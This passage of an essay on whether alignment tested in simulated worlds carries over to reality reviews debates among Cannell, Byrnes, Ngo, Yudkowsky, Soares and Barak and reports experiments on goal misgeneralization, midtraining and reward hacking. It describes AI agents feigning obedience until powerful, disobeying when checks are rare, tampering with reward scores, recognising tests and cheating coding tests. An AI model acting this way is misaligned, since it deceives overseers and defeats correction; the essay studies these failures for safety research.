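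He also asks how many other agents a test requires. A small village is probably enough to expose many kinds of psychopath, but it can't show how an agent treats outsiders. Cannell replied that large populations need little computing power. By his estimate, a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once if they shared most of their skills and memories, and simple game characters could fill the rest of the world. McCluskey remained sceptical, partly because the developers also need to try out many different sets of instincts, which is hard to do with minds that are mostly the same. A commenter on the review doubted that anyone could supply suitably humanlike companions without first uploading real humans. Simple game characters are a poor substitute in a test of altruism, because an agent that mistreats them may have correctly noticed that they have no minds.

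The size of the simulated world is another difficulty. McCluskey worries that an agent in a world with few resources will be less ambitious than it would be in ours. But if the world appears to have as many resources as ours, the agent might try to build a planet-sized computer, which the simulation couldn't run. The developers would have to shut the world down, or let the attempt fail and risk revealing to the agent that its world is simulated.

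Cannell argues that the physics of a simbox shouldn't allow anything made of matter to compute. The agents' minds would be separate from that matter, as many people have believed about their own minds. The world could still look as vast as ours, since video games already generate enormous universes with little computation.

McCluskey sees a fair amount of promise in the approach but expects it to fail by default. He thinks either computing costs will make it uncompetitive or developers will release agents after inadequate testing.

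### What simulated agents never learn about themselves

A simulated agent whose mind is separate from the simulated matter can't find, copy or rewrite its own brain. A critic raised this with Cannell in an online exchange about the "first critical try", the idea that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning an AI dangerous enough to kill everyone. The critic argued that once such an agent leaves the simulation, it discovers that it exists at a physical place in the world and can interfere with itself there. Training can't have discouraged this, the critic said, because the agent had no way to do it in the simulation. The critic also warned that some behaviour may appear only in systems larger than those the developers had tested.

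Cannell replied that people also believed for centuries that mind and matter were separate, and that an AI powerful enough to be worrying could probably cope with learning that they aren't. More importantly, he said, the plan doesn't require transferring memories or full models. It mostly transfers the "architectural prior", the built-in structure that shapes what an agent becomes as it learns. The new agent can learn about computers as it grows up, so it never has to make the discovery the critic described.

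This is a good reply to the worry about a sudden shock. But the developers would still have tested the design only on agents that couldn't alter themselves. The agent at the accounting firm would know that its weights are stored in a file, and the apprentice wizards in the simulation never had to decide what to do with that kind of knowledge. Magic might partly address this, since a spell that duplicates the caster or changes what she wants would create some of the same temptations without mentioning computers.

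Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, makes a more general version of the objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. Hiding the concept of computation helps keep agents inside the simulation, but it also creates a distribution shift between the simulation and reality. Simboxes measure how well a training method aligns agents raised in simulation, while everyone outside depends on how well it aligns agents raised in the real world. Byrnes argues that the same method could work well in simulation and badly in reality, even if no agent ever moves between the two.

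Cannell answered that the shift from people born around the year 0 to people born in 2000 seems "fairly inconsequential" for human alignment, and that a useful method should be at least as robust. The comparison fits his proposal because a modern person is a new individual, raised in a different world with much the same inborn traits. But it may be too optimistic. Many Romans who loved their families also kept slaves, so those traits can lead to very different treatment of outsiders. People in both periods also had roughly the same power over their own minds, which would not be true of the wizard and the accounting agent.

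Byrnes would prefer to use simboxes to check a theory of why a method should produce aligned agents. With a theory, developers know which failures to look for and which differences between the worlds could matter. They lack that guidance if they simply adjust the method until the agents behave. Cannell replied that tinkering drove most of the progress in deep learning and that developers will mostly have to settle for it here. Despite his doubts, Byrnes thinks simbox testing is an excellent idea as an extra layer of protection, and he wants people to start building the software for it now.

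### Agents that have read about simulations

Developers now build many agents on language models, which learn from human text that describes computers, simulations and tests of AI systems. Such a model still has this knowledge when it is placed in a simulated fantasy village.

This removes the ignorance that much of Cannell's proposal depends on. Hidden judges are less useful when the agent can guess that they exist, and researchers have found that language models can recognise tests. The religious problem also returns, because an agent might behave well to earn release from a developer, just as it might to earn paradise from a god. Cannell advised against putting an agent that had absorbed much of the internet in a simbox, partly because its awareness could spoil the test.

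The cost estimate may also be too low. If much of a model's ability comes from human text, developers learn less about the model they mean to release from exploratory runs without that text. They might have to do simbox runs in addition to their ordinary ones, which could bring the total close to $2N$ runs instead of $N+1$.

Developers could try to restore the ignorance by controlling what a model reads. *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data* (2024) describes current models as extremely worldly and predicts that later ones will learn largely, perhaps entirely, from text that other models write to order. Such a model would be highly skilled but would know only what its developers chose to include. The essay argues that developers would then not need a fantasy world, because a world very close to ours with a few altered facts would be enough. Unlike Cannell's wizards, the model itself would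 later work in the real world, perhaps after a short final phase of training on real data.

That would take very careful editing, because the models that write the text have read about computers. Changing an existing model's beliefs looks even harder. The forum discussion *Alignment pretraining could backfire* quotes a finding that beliefs implanted through synthetic documents are brittle when they contradict basic knowledge about the world. The models in that finding already had such knowledge, so it is weaker evidence about a model that never acquired it.

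*CERN for AI* (Bojić, Cinelli and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach and puts realism first. It proposes a digital city that replicates real life, with language models as its citizens, where developers would test and align such models. An accounting firm would fit into this city much better than into a world of wizards. But the proposal is purely theoretical, and it gives up ignorance, because the citizens would know what a simulation is.

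The central idea of Cannell's proposal applies even if the agents know they are in a simulation. Developers can train several models by different methods, put them in situations where their interests conflict with others', examine their reasoning and behaviour, and use the best method to train the model they release. The results will be harder to trust if the models recognise the tests, but comparing the methods can still be informative if every model recognises them about equally often.

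*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment of roughly this kind, without the simulated world. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights each and varied the amount of training text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while extra documents about aligned AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. A developer could apply these findings to a new model without transferring anything from the old ones, although they might not hold for much larger models.

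The experiment also counts against using simulated worlds without computers. The text about AI in these models' training data strongly affected their behavior, and an apprentice wizard's training data would contain no such text. A method that worked on wizards would still be untested on an agent trained on many stories about machines like itself.

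## The case that the real world offers what no simulation did

A simulated world without computers can't show what its agents would do with a computer. Every simulation leaves out something like this. Even if the developers add strongboxes and stop buttons to the helper's games, the accounting firm will still give it options that the games lacked. Sceptics argue that the missing options matter most. In the real world, an agent may be able to change the record of its own success, stop pretending to obey, disobey without punishment, or take power.

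### The number in register 7

Byrnes, who supports simboxes only as an extra layer of protection, gave the clearest example of a new action in an online discussion of the helper's training plan. When a game ends, the code works out how far the farmer's original wish came true and writes the result in one location in the server's memory, say register 7. Training might leave the helper with either of these goals:

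- make the farmer's wish come true
- make the number in register 7 as high as possible

Inside the game, the helper can only change register 7 by way of the farmer's wish. Let $S(a)$ be how well action $a$ serves the farmer, and $N(a)$ the number that ends up in the register. Then

$$N(a) = S(a) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ available in the game.}$$

Suppose a helper's goal is either to help the farmer, scored by $S$, or to maximize the number in a register, $N$. If mending the well scores 8 and leaving it half-dug scores 3 on both measures, the helper mends the well under either goal, and more games with the same choices wouldn't show which goal it has. If the helper can also break into the server and write 1,000,000 in the register (action $h$), the two scores differ. The farmer still has no water, so $S(h) = 0$, but $N(h) = 1{,}000{,}000$.

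Instead of register 7, the accounting firm may have a spreadsheet where clients rate its service from 1 to 10. A helper that had learned to raise the recorded satisfaction score could just edit the spreadsheet.

Byrnes was answering the plan's proposer, who writes as Aiyen. Aiyen had argued that the helper gains nothing by changing what the farmer wants, because the games score the farmer's original wishes. Aiyen compared the helper to AlphaGo, which doesn't draw smiley faces on the Go board, because doing so never won it a game. The helper should likewise have no reason to tamper with the farmer's wishes, on this argument.

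Scoring the agent against the farmer's original wishes protects the farmer's mind from manipulation, but it doesn't protect the register from tampering. Byrnes is concerned with what the agent will actually do, whatever strategies the score was meant to reward. A helper that never had the chance to break into the server has no experience of whether that is a good plan. It has to generalize from what it learned in other cases, and no reward has tested that generalization. The comparison with AlphaGo doesn't help much, since AlphaGo could only choose where to put the next stone.

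Aiyen thought that if the helper could reach the server during training, an attempt to hack the simulation would at least warn the developers, though a deceptive agent might hold back. But Byrnes had already pointed out that once the helper can write to the memory, the developers can't be sure it receives the reward they intended. It might even delete the register. If it raises its own score, training will reinforce the break-in.

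The developers could add a decoy to the games, such as a village ledger of granted wishes that the helper could forge, while keeping it from changing the real score. Training could then teach the helper to care about the wish rather than the ledger. This is worth doing, but the games still can't train the helper to leave the real score alone when it could change it, because training stops working once the helper can change the number that controls its reward.

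The example nearly proves that an agent can behave perfectly in a sandbox while having a goal that would be disastrous outside it, but it does not show that training would produce such a goal. A helper trained only on farms and wells would have no obvious way to form the idea of a memory register, although if the agent were built on a language model, its training text would have described them. Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions, so goals that earn the same score aren't equally likely. Nobody knows whether "help the farmer" or "raise the number" is simpler for a network.

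Byrnes also expects some wrong goals to make no sense. Some people like to carry a rabbit's foot for luck, though nothing in our evolutionary history made that useful. He thinks a coincidence can leave a mind valuing something irrelevant, and that the same could happen to an AI.

### The chief executive who hoards

Training tends to strengthen other motives because they are useful throughout, whereas the register goal is useless to the helper until it can reach the register.

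Richard Ngo's essay on obedience suggested giving agents orders that conflict with their other motives. He describes the danger those orders are meant to prevent. An agent spends most of its training in a crowded simulated world, where amassing resources helps in nearly every situation. The developers then train it briefly as a chief executive, a job in which it shouldn't hoard anything for itself. The agent might lose its desire for resources, or it might keep the desire and realise that it will get more in the long run by feigning obedience until it has more power. In either case it does the job well, at least for a while.

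Ngo thinks the pretence is more likely because it requires one extra inference, whereas losing the desire means removing a motive that training had reinforced for a very long time. He compares this to humans, whose basic drives have survived 10,000 years of civilisation, a period far less than 1% of the time since the first mammals.

A simple calculation shows why a hoarder would wait. Suppose the executive could divert \$1 million in its first year, after which the board would dismiss it. If it behaves for five years, it will control enough to divert \$50 million, with a 30% chance that someone exposes it first and it gets nothing. Waiting is worth

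$$0.7 \times 50 = 35$$

million dollars, so the hoarder behaves. A promotion that gives it control of more money later makes good behaviour more attractive now.

The same reasoning weakens the training orders meant to catch hoarders. A hoarder that expects to lose a hundred sacks of grain for disobeying will burn ten when told to. Trainers could give the order on the last day of a game, when obeying can no longer earn the agent anything in that world. That should expose a hoarder that cares only about the game, but not one that knows it is in training, wants to keep its motives, and expects the trainers to change its weights if it refuses.

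A commenter on Ngo's essay raised a similar problem. If agents learn to value their own survival before they learn to follow instructions, they may follow instructions only because doing so helps them survive. Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but hoped that trainers could start giving instructions perhaps 20% of the way through training, when the agents' motives were less fixed. The agents would not work as chief executives until 99% of the way through. The early instructions could also directly oppose the agents' motives, which is much harder to arrange in a real job.

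The argument about the extra inference is weaker than it sounds. The number of steps in an English description is a poor guide to how much training must change a network, and Ngo offers no measurements. A hoarder also needs skill to keep up its pretence, and some would probably give themselves away. Aiyen points out in a comment listed under *Alignment and Deep Learning* that a less capable AI might not see that it needs to act nice, might do it badly, or might think too soon that it was winning.

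Byrnes considers instrumental convergence likely, though not inevitable, in sufficiently capable agents that care about outcomes, according to a forum summary of his *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. Instrumental convergence means that agents with very different final goals come to want the same useful things, such as money or their own survival. If he is right, the company can't treat the executive's good record as strong evidence of a good motive, because a patient hoarder would have the same record.

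### Obedience from fear

If developers delete every simulated agent that disobeys, some of the survivors may care about obeying, while others may obey because they want to live and know what happens to those who refuse. Outside the simulation, the second group may no longer face that threat, and so may lose their reason to obey.

Let $c$ be what it costs a frightened agent to obey, $L$ what it loses if someone punishes it, and $q$ the probability that disobedience leads to punishment. It obeys when

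$$qL > c.$$

In the simulation, the code checks every decision, so $q = 1$. If $L = 100$ and $c = 5$, the agent obeys every time. At the accounting firm, the partners might check one in fifty of the helper's decisions. Then $q = 0.02$ and $qL = 2$, which is less than $c$, so the frightened helper disobeys, although neither its fear nor its reasoning has changed.

The firm can raise $q$ by checking more of the helper's work and threatening to shut it down. That is how employers deal with dishonest staff, and it may be enough for a helper with limited abilities. It works less well if the helper learns to hide what it does or to stop the partners from shutting it down.

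If disobedience is always punished, selecting agents by punishment can't distinguish loyalty from fear. Developers could learn more by creating situations where the agent believes it can disobey safely. They then couldn't punish it for what it did there, or later agents would learn that disobedience can be punished even when it seems safe. Cannell's hidden judges are one way to create such situations, but they work only if the agents don't suspect that anyone is watching.

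Selection can also make agents too suspicious. If everyone in a simulated village obeys a voice from the sky, a villager can get food by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". The villagers who do best will be those who ignore any instruction that doesn't match the exact form of the developers' commands, which might always begin with a trumpet. An agent with that habit might ignore a hurried message from a partner at the firm saying "stop the payment", because it doesn't match the form of the commands in its simulation.

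The firm needs some of this suspicion, since the helper also receives fake invoices from fraudsters. It becomes a problem when the helper recognises genuine orders by a feature that only the simulation had. Trainers could vary the trumpets and voices, and give every genuine order a code that the helper could also check at the firm. The helper would then obey anyone who stole the code. Still, relying on the wrong feature seems easier to fix than obedience from fear, because the trainers can see in advance which signals the firm will use.

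### Power that a simulation cannot supply

An agent may also behave well because it is too weak for bad behaviour to be worthwhile. It might wait to misbehave until it has more computing power than any simulated world can offer, or more influence than it could have in a simulated village, and until then the developers would see only a cautious, helpful agent.

Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* calls this the King Lear problem. Lear has to decide how much power to give each of his daughters, but he has only seen how they behave while he has power over them.

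Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody should build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, give a fuller version in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first let him play dictator of your town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and deny him the real job, so you learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do if he could order the army to intimidate parliament.

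Some proponents of this case divide the development of AI into a time before it could kill everyone and a time after. Developers must test alignment in the first period, but it has to hold in the second, when a failure would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

Cannell's final test, in which one simulated agent gains power over all the others, is meant to give Bob the whole country without endangering anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this can work. An AI that mistakes fake weapons for real ones is less capable than the AI the developers are worried about. Being told that you have a weapon that could kill your operators is also different from building one yourself and understanding it in detail.

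They accept that developers with a very good theory of how an AI thinks could do better, since they might be able to produce in a lab nearly the same mental state the AI would have when it really could take over. But nobody could check that part of the theory until the real opportunity came. The AI's mind may also change a great deal before then, especially if it builds successors smarter than itself.

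Newtonian mechanics is their example of a theory that passed a huge number of tests and still failed under new conditions. Suppose that, before relativity was discovered, aliens had promised us great wealth for delivering a parcel between the stars at nearly the speed of light, and threatened to destroy us if we failed. Physicists could have cited many successful predictions of Newton's theory. But at 90% of the speed of light, his formula gives less than half of a ship's true momentum. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit that nobody could explain.

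Newton's laws show that a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, which is a fair warning against overconfidence. But the same laws also carried over from cannonballs to planets, which is a very large shift. The example doesn't show whether a particular method of alignment will fail in new conditions.

Some researchers would rather leave the AI unsure whether its opportunity is real. They would train it in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this a few times, so that even in deployment it might suspect that it is still inside a simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* that an AI has many ways to work out that it isn't in one.

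### One attempt or many

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, rejects the sharp line between before and after. He expects AI's abilities to grow continuously and developers to give it more responsibility along the way. In his version of the story, there are many Bobs, who start as interns, become managers, and perhaps later run a real town and then a province. The book's disaster would require all of them to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak considers possible but highly unlikely.

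He expects increasingly large failures long before one could kill everyone. People could still ignore these warnings, in which case they would have failed despite having many chances. He doesn't claim AI will be safe by default, and he thinks current alignment methods won't scale.

Yudkowsky answered in the discussion that continuous progress doesn't remove the problem. He argued that at some point people go from being able to learn from failure to being killed by it, and what they learned before that point still has to work after it.

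One participant in that discussion tried to work out what continuous progress would look like. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will try once it reaches 23%. For 22 days it looks harmless. A cautious company might trick the AI into believing that its chance is five points higher than it really is. If the AI acts at a believed chance $\tau$ and the company inflates its belief by $\delta$, the real chance when it acts is

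$$p = \tau - \delta.$$

With $\tau = 23\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the AI tries on day 18, and the company learns something but runs an 18% risk of disaster. If the AI instead waits for 99%, the same trick provokes an attempt when the real chance of disaster is 94%. The company doesn't know $\tau$, and it may not be able to measure what the AI believes.

Barak objected that this AI cares about nothing except taking over, so it gives no sign of its aims until the end. He also objected to treating it as a single agent. With many copies at work, some might act early and get caught. If each of 10,000 copies independently had a one in a thousand chance of giving itself away, the probability that none did would be

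$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005.$$

Copies with the same weights may not be independent, though. If one of them understands why it should wait, the others probably do too.

Another participant described how gradual progress could still leave a gap. Suppose schemers above ability level $X$ can reliably avoid detection, while AI systems can take over only at a much higher level $Y$. Researchers can then study only schemers below $X$, but their methods have to work up to $Y$. The schemers they catch may also be unusual because they were bad at hiding. If $X$ and $Y$ are close together, or if schemers won't wait for each other, the researchers are in a much better position.

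I find Barak's reply strongest against the idea that a harmless assistant will suddenly become a world-ending one. It is weaker against an AI that can hide well, because gradual deployment only helps if failures become visible while people can still correct them.

### Possibility and probability

These arguments describe ways for an agent to behave well in simulation and badly outside it, but they don't establish how often that would happen. They are compatible with each of the four failures having a 2% chance or a 30% chance. If the failures were independent, the probability of at least one would be about 8% in the first case and about 76% in the second.

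Quintin Pope shares the worry about AI but disagrees with much of Yudkowsky's reasoning. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he estimates the overall chance of doom at around 5%. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) go further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objecting that no evidence could count against the case for disaster. They have a stake in the matter, since critics accuse their own work of endangering the world.

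The objection has some force against the argument from power, because every reassuring test so far was run on an AI that couldn't have taken over. But one of Barak's critics said their expectations would change if models failed almost none of the safety tests within their abilities, or if researchers completely understood how GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny language model, works. The critic added that this probably wouldn't change their overall view.

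A more hopeful reply is that people often stay decent in situations that evolution never prepared them for. Byrnes imagines a stranger knocking at his door and asking permission to make copies of human minds that run on a computer. He has never considered whether he cares about such minds, so he would compare them to things he knows, perhaps read some philosophy, and notice which thoughts moved him. An AI with similar social instincts might handle new situations the same way. Pope argues that human values form in ways not very different from deep learning, which would make the comparison more relevant to current AI.

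The human example shows that an agent's good motives can survive a large distribution shift, though people's treatment of animals in factory farms suggests they don't always survive it intact. People also start with social instincts, which the helper lacks unless its developers build them in or its training happens to produce something like them. So the human example supports Cannell's plan to build such instincts into an agent more than it supports training the helper on scores alone.

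## Whether agents learn to serve another's wishes or learn a proxy

The helper may have learned the general rule of serving its principal from its training games, as supporters of the training plan assume, or it may have learned a proxy goal that matched the intended goal throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. Researchers have built small versions of this situation to see which rule an agent learns.

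### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment, from 2021, used neural networks trained from scratch. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and dodges enemies to reach a coin. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents ran and jumped as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end.

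A computer generated the levels, so the agent practised on a huge variety of layouts and learned to handle new obstacles. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent couldn't learn which of the two mattered.

A success rate can hide the fact that an agent has learned a proxy. In a repeat of the experiment that *CoinRun* (2023) describes, the agent trained on 100,000 levels and then collected the moved coin in 59.13% of them. But a baseline agent collected it 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. A character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *Goal Misgeneralization*, which also repeated the experiment, includes a more direct test, in which the coin was made invisible and the agent scored almost exactly the same.

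Langosco's team made the failure much rarer by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and doing so in more levels helped further. A similar maze game, where a mouse had to find cheese, required a larger change to the training levels. The cheese had always been in the top right corner, and the mouse kept heading there until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

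Another of their games shows how a useful means can become a goal. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so a good player spent its time looking for keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which were only a display of those it already had. The agent behaved like a simple version of Ngo's hoarding executive, but without any cunning.

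It can be hard to tell what goal such an agent is pursuing. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. So the researchers made the end wall permeable. If the agent's goal were to be at the wall, it should have stayed there, but all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The two parts had learned different proxies, which supports Plaut's doubt that an agent always has one true internal goal.

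### Following the wrong partner

In 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization* reported a failure that nobody had designed. An existing agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world full of obstacles. Each game had its own correct order, which the agent didn't know at the start. It gained points for visiting the right next sphere, lost points for visiting a wrong one, and could see the points it had just received. In many games it had a partner, a simple program that visited the spheres in the correct order and sometimes vanished partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

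The researchers then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent kept following it and losing points, whereas a sensible agent would have noticed the penalty after a sphere or two and started exploring by itself. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

This example bears on obedience more closely than the coin example does, because the proxy was following another agent. In training, following the partner was always a good way to find the right order, so the agent never had to learn *why* it should follow. The reward was for visiting the spheres in the right order, not for following itself, though training included a side task of predicting where the partner was. The agent could also see when it lost points, so it had the information it needed.

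The agent copied its partner's route, but this fulfilled no wish of the partner's. Supporters of simulated training might still find it encouraging that the agent kept following despite heavy losses, since a loyal helper should sometimes act at its own expense.

If everyone who gave the helper instructions in its games was entitled to give them, the rules "do what the principal wants" and "do what anyone giving instructions wants" would earn the same score. At the accounting firm, a helper with the second rule would pay the fraudster's fake invoices, and it might keep paying them even with bank statements open that showed the balance falling.

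Training with a wider range of partners, including bad ones, should teach the sphere agent to choose whom to follow. For the helper, this means including impostors in the games, and the developers would first have to think of the relevant kinds.

The helper also relies on asking questions, and the same 2022 paper shows how an agent can learn to ask without learning what asking is for. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, written as letters. In each example, the model asked for both values and then answered. It then asked "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

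In a hypothetical example from the paper that is closer to the accounting firm, an AI system learns to arrange Alice's social life while she always meets friends in restaurants. Then a pandemic begins and she asks for a video call. A system that has learned to book restaurants may understand that she'd rather stay at home and still try to talk her into going out. Knowing Alice better wouldn't make the system more helpful, because it isn't using that knowledge to serve her. Restaurants were a constant feature of its training, like the coin's position, and any training set has many constant features that no one thinks to list.

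Most of these failures are demonstrations in situations that researchers chose so that the intended goal and a proxy would lead to different behavior. They therefore provide little evidence of how often such failures happen without a deliberate setup, as *Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges. The game-playing agents also started training with no concept of a coin or a partner. Language models were trained on text about loyal servants, con artists and people who follow orders too literally, so they might have a better chance of learning the intended rule.

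### The Charter and the cheapest crew

Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation a language model will meet. One remedy is alignment midtraining. After the model has learned from general text, but before it practises particular tasks, the developers train it on many documents describing the principles they want it to have. They hope it will interpret its later training according to those principles. The equivalent for the helper would be reading many documents about faithful assistants before its first game.

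Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this hope in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world called Dispatch in which the model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow either of two principles. The Charter shares out the work by giving each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties, and never mentions price. Under Coin, the model hires the cheapest crew. When the two disagreed, the Charter's crew cost about one and a half times as much as Coin's on average.

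The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then practised on 8,192 examples in which either principle led to the same crew. These examples taught the job without showing which principle was behind it, just as the original CoinRun levels didn't show whether the coin mattered. The researchers then tested both copies on voyages for which the two principles led to different crews.

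With only these ambiguous examples, the documents decided the outcome. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite principle:

| Documents describe | Practice examples | Test choices that match the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | all ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour Coin | 13% |
| Coin | all ambiguous | 92% |
| Coin | 2% favour Charter | 46% |

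The documents contained about 190 million tokens (words or parts of words), but 164 examples were enough to reverse their effect.

About 2% of the training examples were enough to spoil the dispatcher, the same share that fixed the CoinRun agent, and probably for a similar reason. The other 8,028 examples fit both principles equally well, so almost everything the model learned from practice about choosing between them came from the remaining 164. This is encouraging for Ngo's plan to give agents orders that conflict with their other motives, since a small number of such orders might have a large effect. But mistakes in the simulation would have a large effect too. If a bug in two games out of a hundred gave the helper points for neglecting the farmer, those games might teach it the most about whether to care about the farmer.

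The result is a little less damning than it looks, because a model that sees 164 clear examples of hiring the cheapest crew has some reason to think its trainers want that. If they do, it has learned the right lesson. But the model treats a mistake in the data the same way as a deliberate correction.

Asking the model about its principles wouldn't have revealed the change. The Charter-trained copy that now mostly hired the cheapest crew still knew the Charter's rules, and claimed to prefer rules over profit about as often as the copy that followed them. A helper could likewise describe its duties to the partners very well but not follow them when handling the invoices.

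Baines and colleagues also tested whether the principle extended to rules the model had read about but never practised. They left two of the Charter's seven clauses out of the practice examples, which this time all clearly favoured the Charter. One model followed the missing clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that hadn't read the Charter documents. In a smaller model, the documents raised the figure only from 26% to 37%. Some of the documents contained worked examples of those clauses, and the benefit shrank when the researchers replaced them with general descriptions. So the models carried something over from the rules they practised to those they had only read about, but much less than a conscientious new employee would.

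The results were worse in a second setting, a fictional programming language called Python 4, which has a third truth value named "Perhaps". Practice made the models better at the rules it covered, but they used the other rules less as practice went on.

The kind of training also mattered. The first experiments had the model imitate correct answers, whereas an agent in a simulated world usually learns by trial and reward. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for correct assignments, without letting it reason first, the Charter documents made little difference and the model usually chose profit. A version that could reason sometimes quoted the Charter word for word, used it to narrow down the crews, and then hired the cheapest one. The researchers don't know whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

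Most of these experiments had only one run per condition, and dispatch is a simple task. AI companies may also have better, unpublished methods.

### Cheating that spreads

A bug in a simulated world can affect a model's behaviour beyond the task it occurs in. Models that learn one narrow kind of misbehaviour sometimes start misbehaving in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this happened to models trained in the coding environments it uses for its own products. The models found ways to pass tests without solving the problems, and afterwards behaved badly in situations unrelated to code. Outsiders couldn't check this directly, because Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights or the details of its training.

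In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it with models anyone can download. They gave the models hard programming problems in a sandbox with three deliberate weaknesses. For example, a program could quit before the tests ran and report success, or return an object that tests as equal to any answer it is compared with. In one version, the researchers described the tricks in the instructions and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most training settings.

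The cheating spread unevenly across models and tests. By the end of one run, a small model misbehaved in 65% of trials of a test called Frame Colleague, but in only 4% of trials of another test that gave it a chance to disrupt a monitoring system. The largest model barely changed when the instructions described the tricks, and its misalignment score fell in a version that combined those instructions with documents about cheating. Golechha and colleagues tried several times to get consistently high rates across models and tests, but didn't succeed. Part of the effect came before any reward, since two of the models became more misaligned just from reading documents about the tricks.

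These results count against the idea that networks learn only separate tricks for separate tasks. If the model had learned only to quit before the tests ran, we would not expect it to frame anyone. Training changed something more general, perhaps the model's picture of what kind of assistant it is. The optimistic argument needs training in one setting to have broad effects in others, but it also needs those effects to be good, and here rewarding the model for passing tests had bad ones.

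### Good conduct that spreads

Good behaviour can also generalize, though training a model on documents about it may not be enough. *Alignment Pretraining* found that language models behaved better after training on documents about well-behaved AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a 2026 attempt to repeat this result with a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini, followed by extensive training in reasoning. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well, another on the same number about systems that chose badly, and a third on neither set.

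On multiple-choice questions close to the documents' subject, the copies ranked in the expected order. In ordinary conversations, the copy that had read about good AI and the copy that had read about bad AI mostly behaved alike. On agentic tasks, such as coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, all three copies averaged about the same. The researchers suspect that both sets of documents mainly drew the model's attention to alignment as a subject.

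Rewarding good conduct directly gave a much better result. In another OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reward training with conversations written to test traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A typical user might demand a rushed software update for 620 warehouse robots so that the lights look brighter for a visitor. The model earned reward for finding a safer way to help.

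The trained model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 other tests and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher.

In a stricter experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues added only conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40%, which still left much to fix. The experiment is probably the strongest evidence so far that good behaviour learned in one kind of situation can carry over to very different ones.

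One of their controls gives some evidence against the obedience argument. The researchers kept the same mixture of conversations but rewarded the model for general helpfulness and following instructions. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits improved seven. So the conversations alone weren't enough, and rewarding the model for following instructions didn't make it more honest or careful elsewhere.

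Those ten tests mostly measured other things, such as deception and medical accuracy, so they don't test obedience directly. The comparison model may also have had so much training in following instructions that a little more made no difference. Still, this result doesn't support the hope that obedience learned in simulation will bring honesty and restraint with it.

### Whose wishes the model serves

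None of these experiments shows whether a model that behaves well is serving its user, its developer or the program that scores it. In training, the same behaviour usually serves all three, just as one behaviour served both the farmer's wish and the number in register 7 in Byrnes's example.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. Programmers can write many loops in Python either as an ordinary loop or in a compact form called a list comprehension. The researchers took two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewards the compact form while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other set reversed the preferences. Then both copies wrote programs. If $G$ is the grader, $D$ the developer and $f$ the compact form, the measure is

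$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

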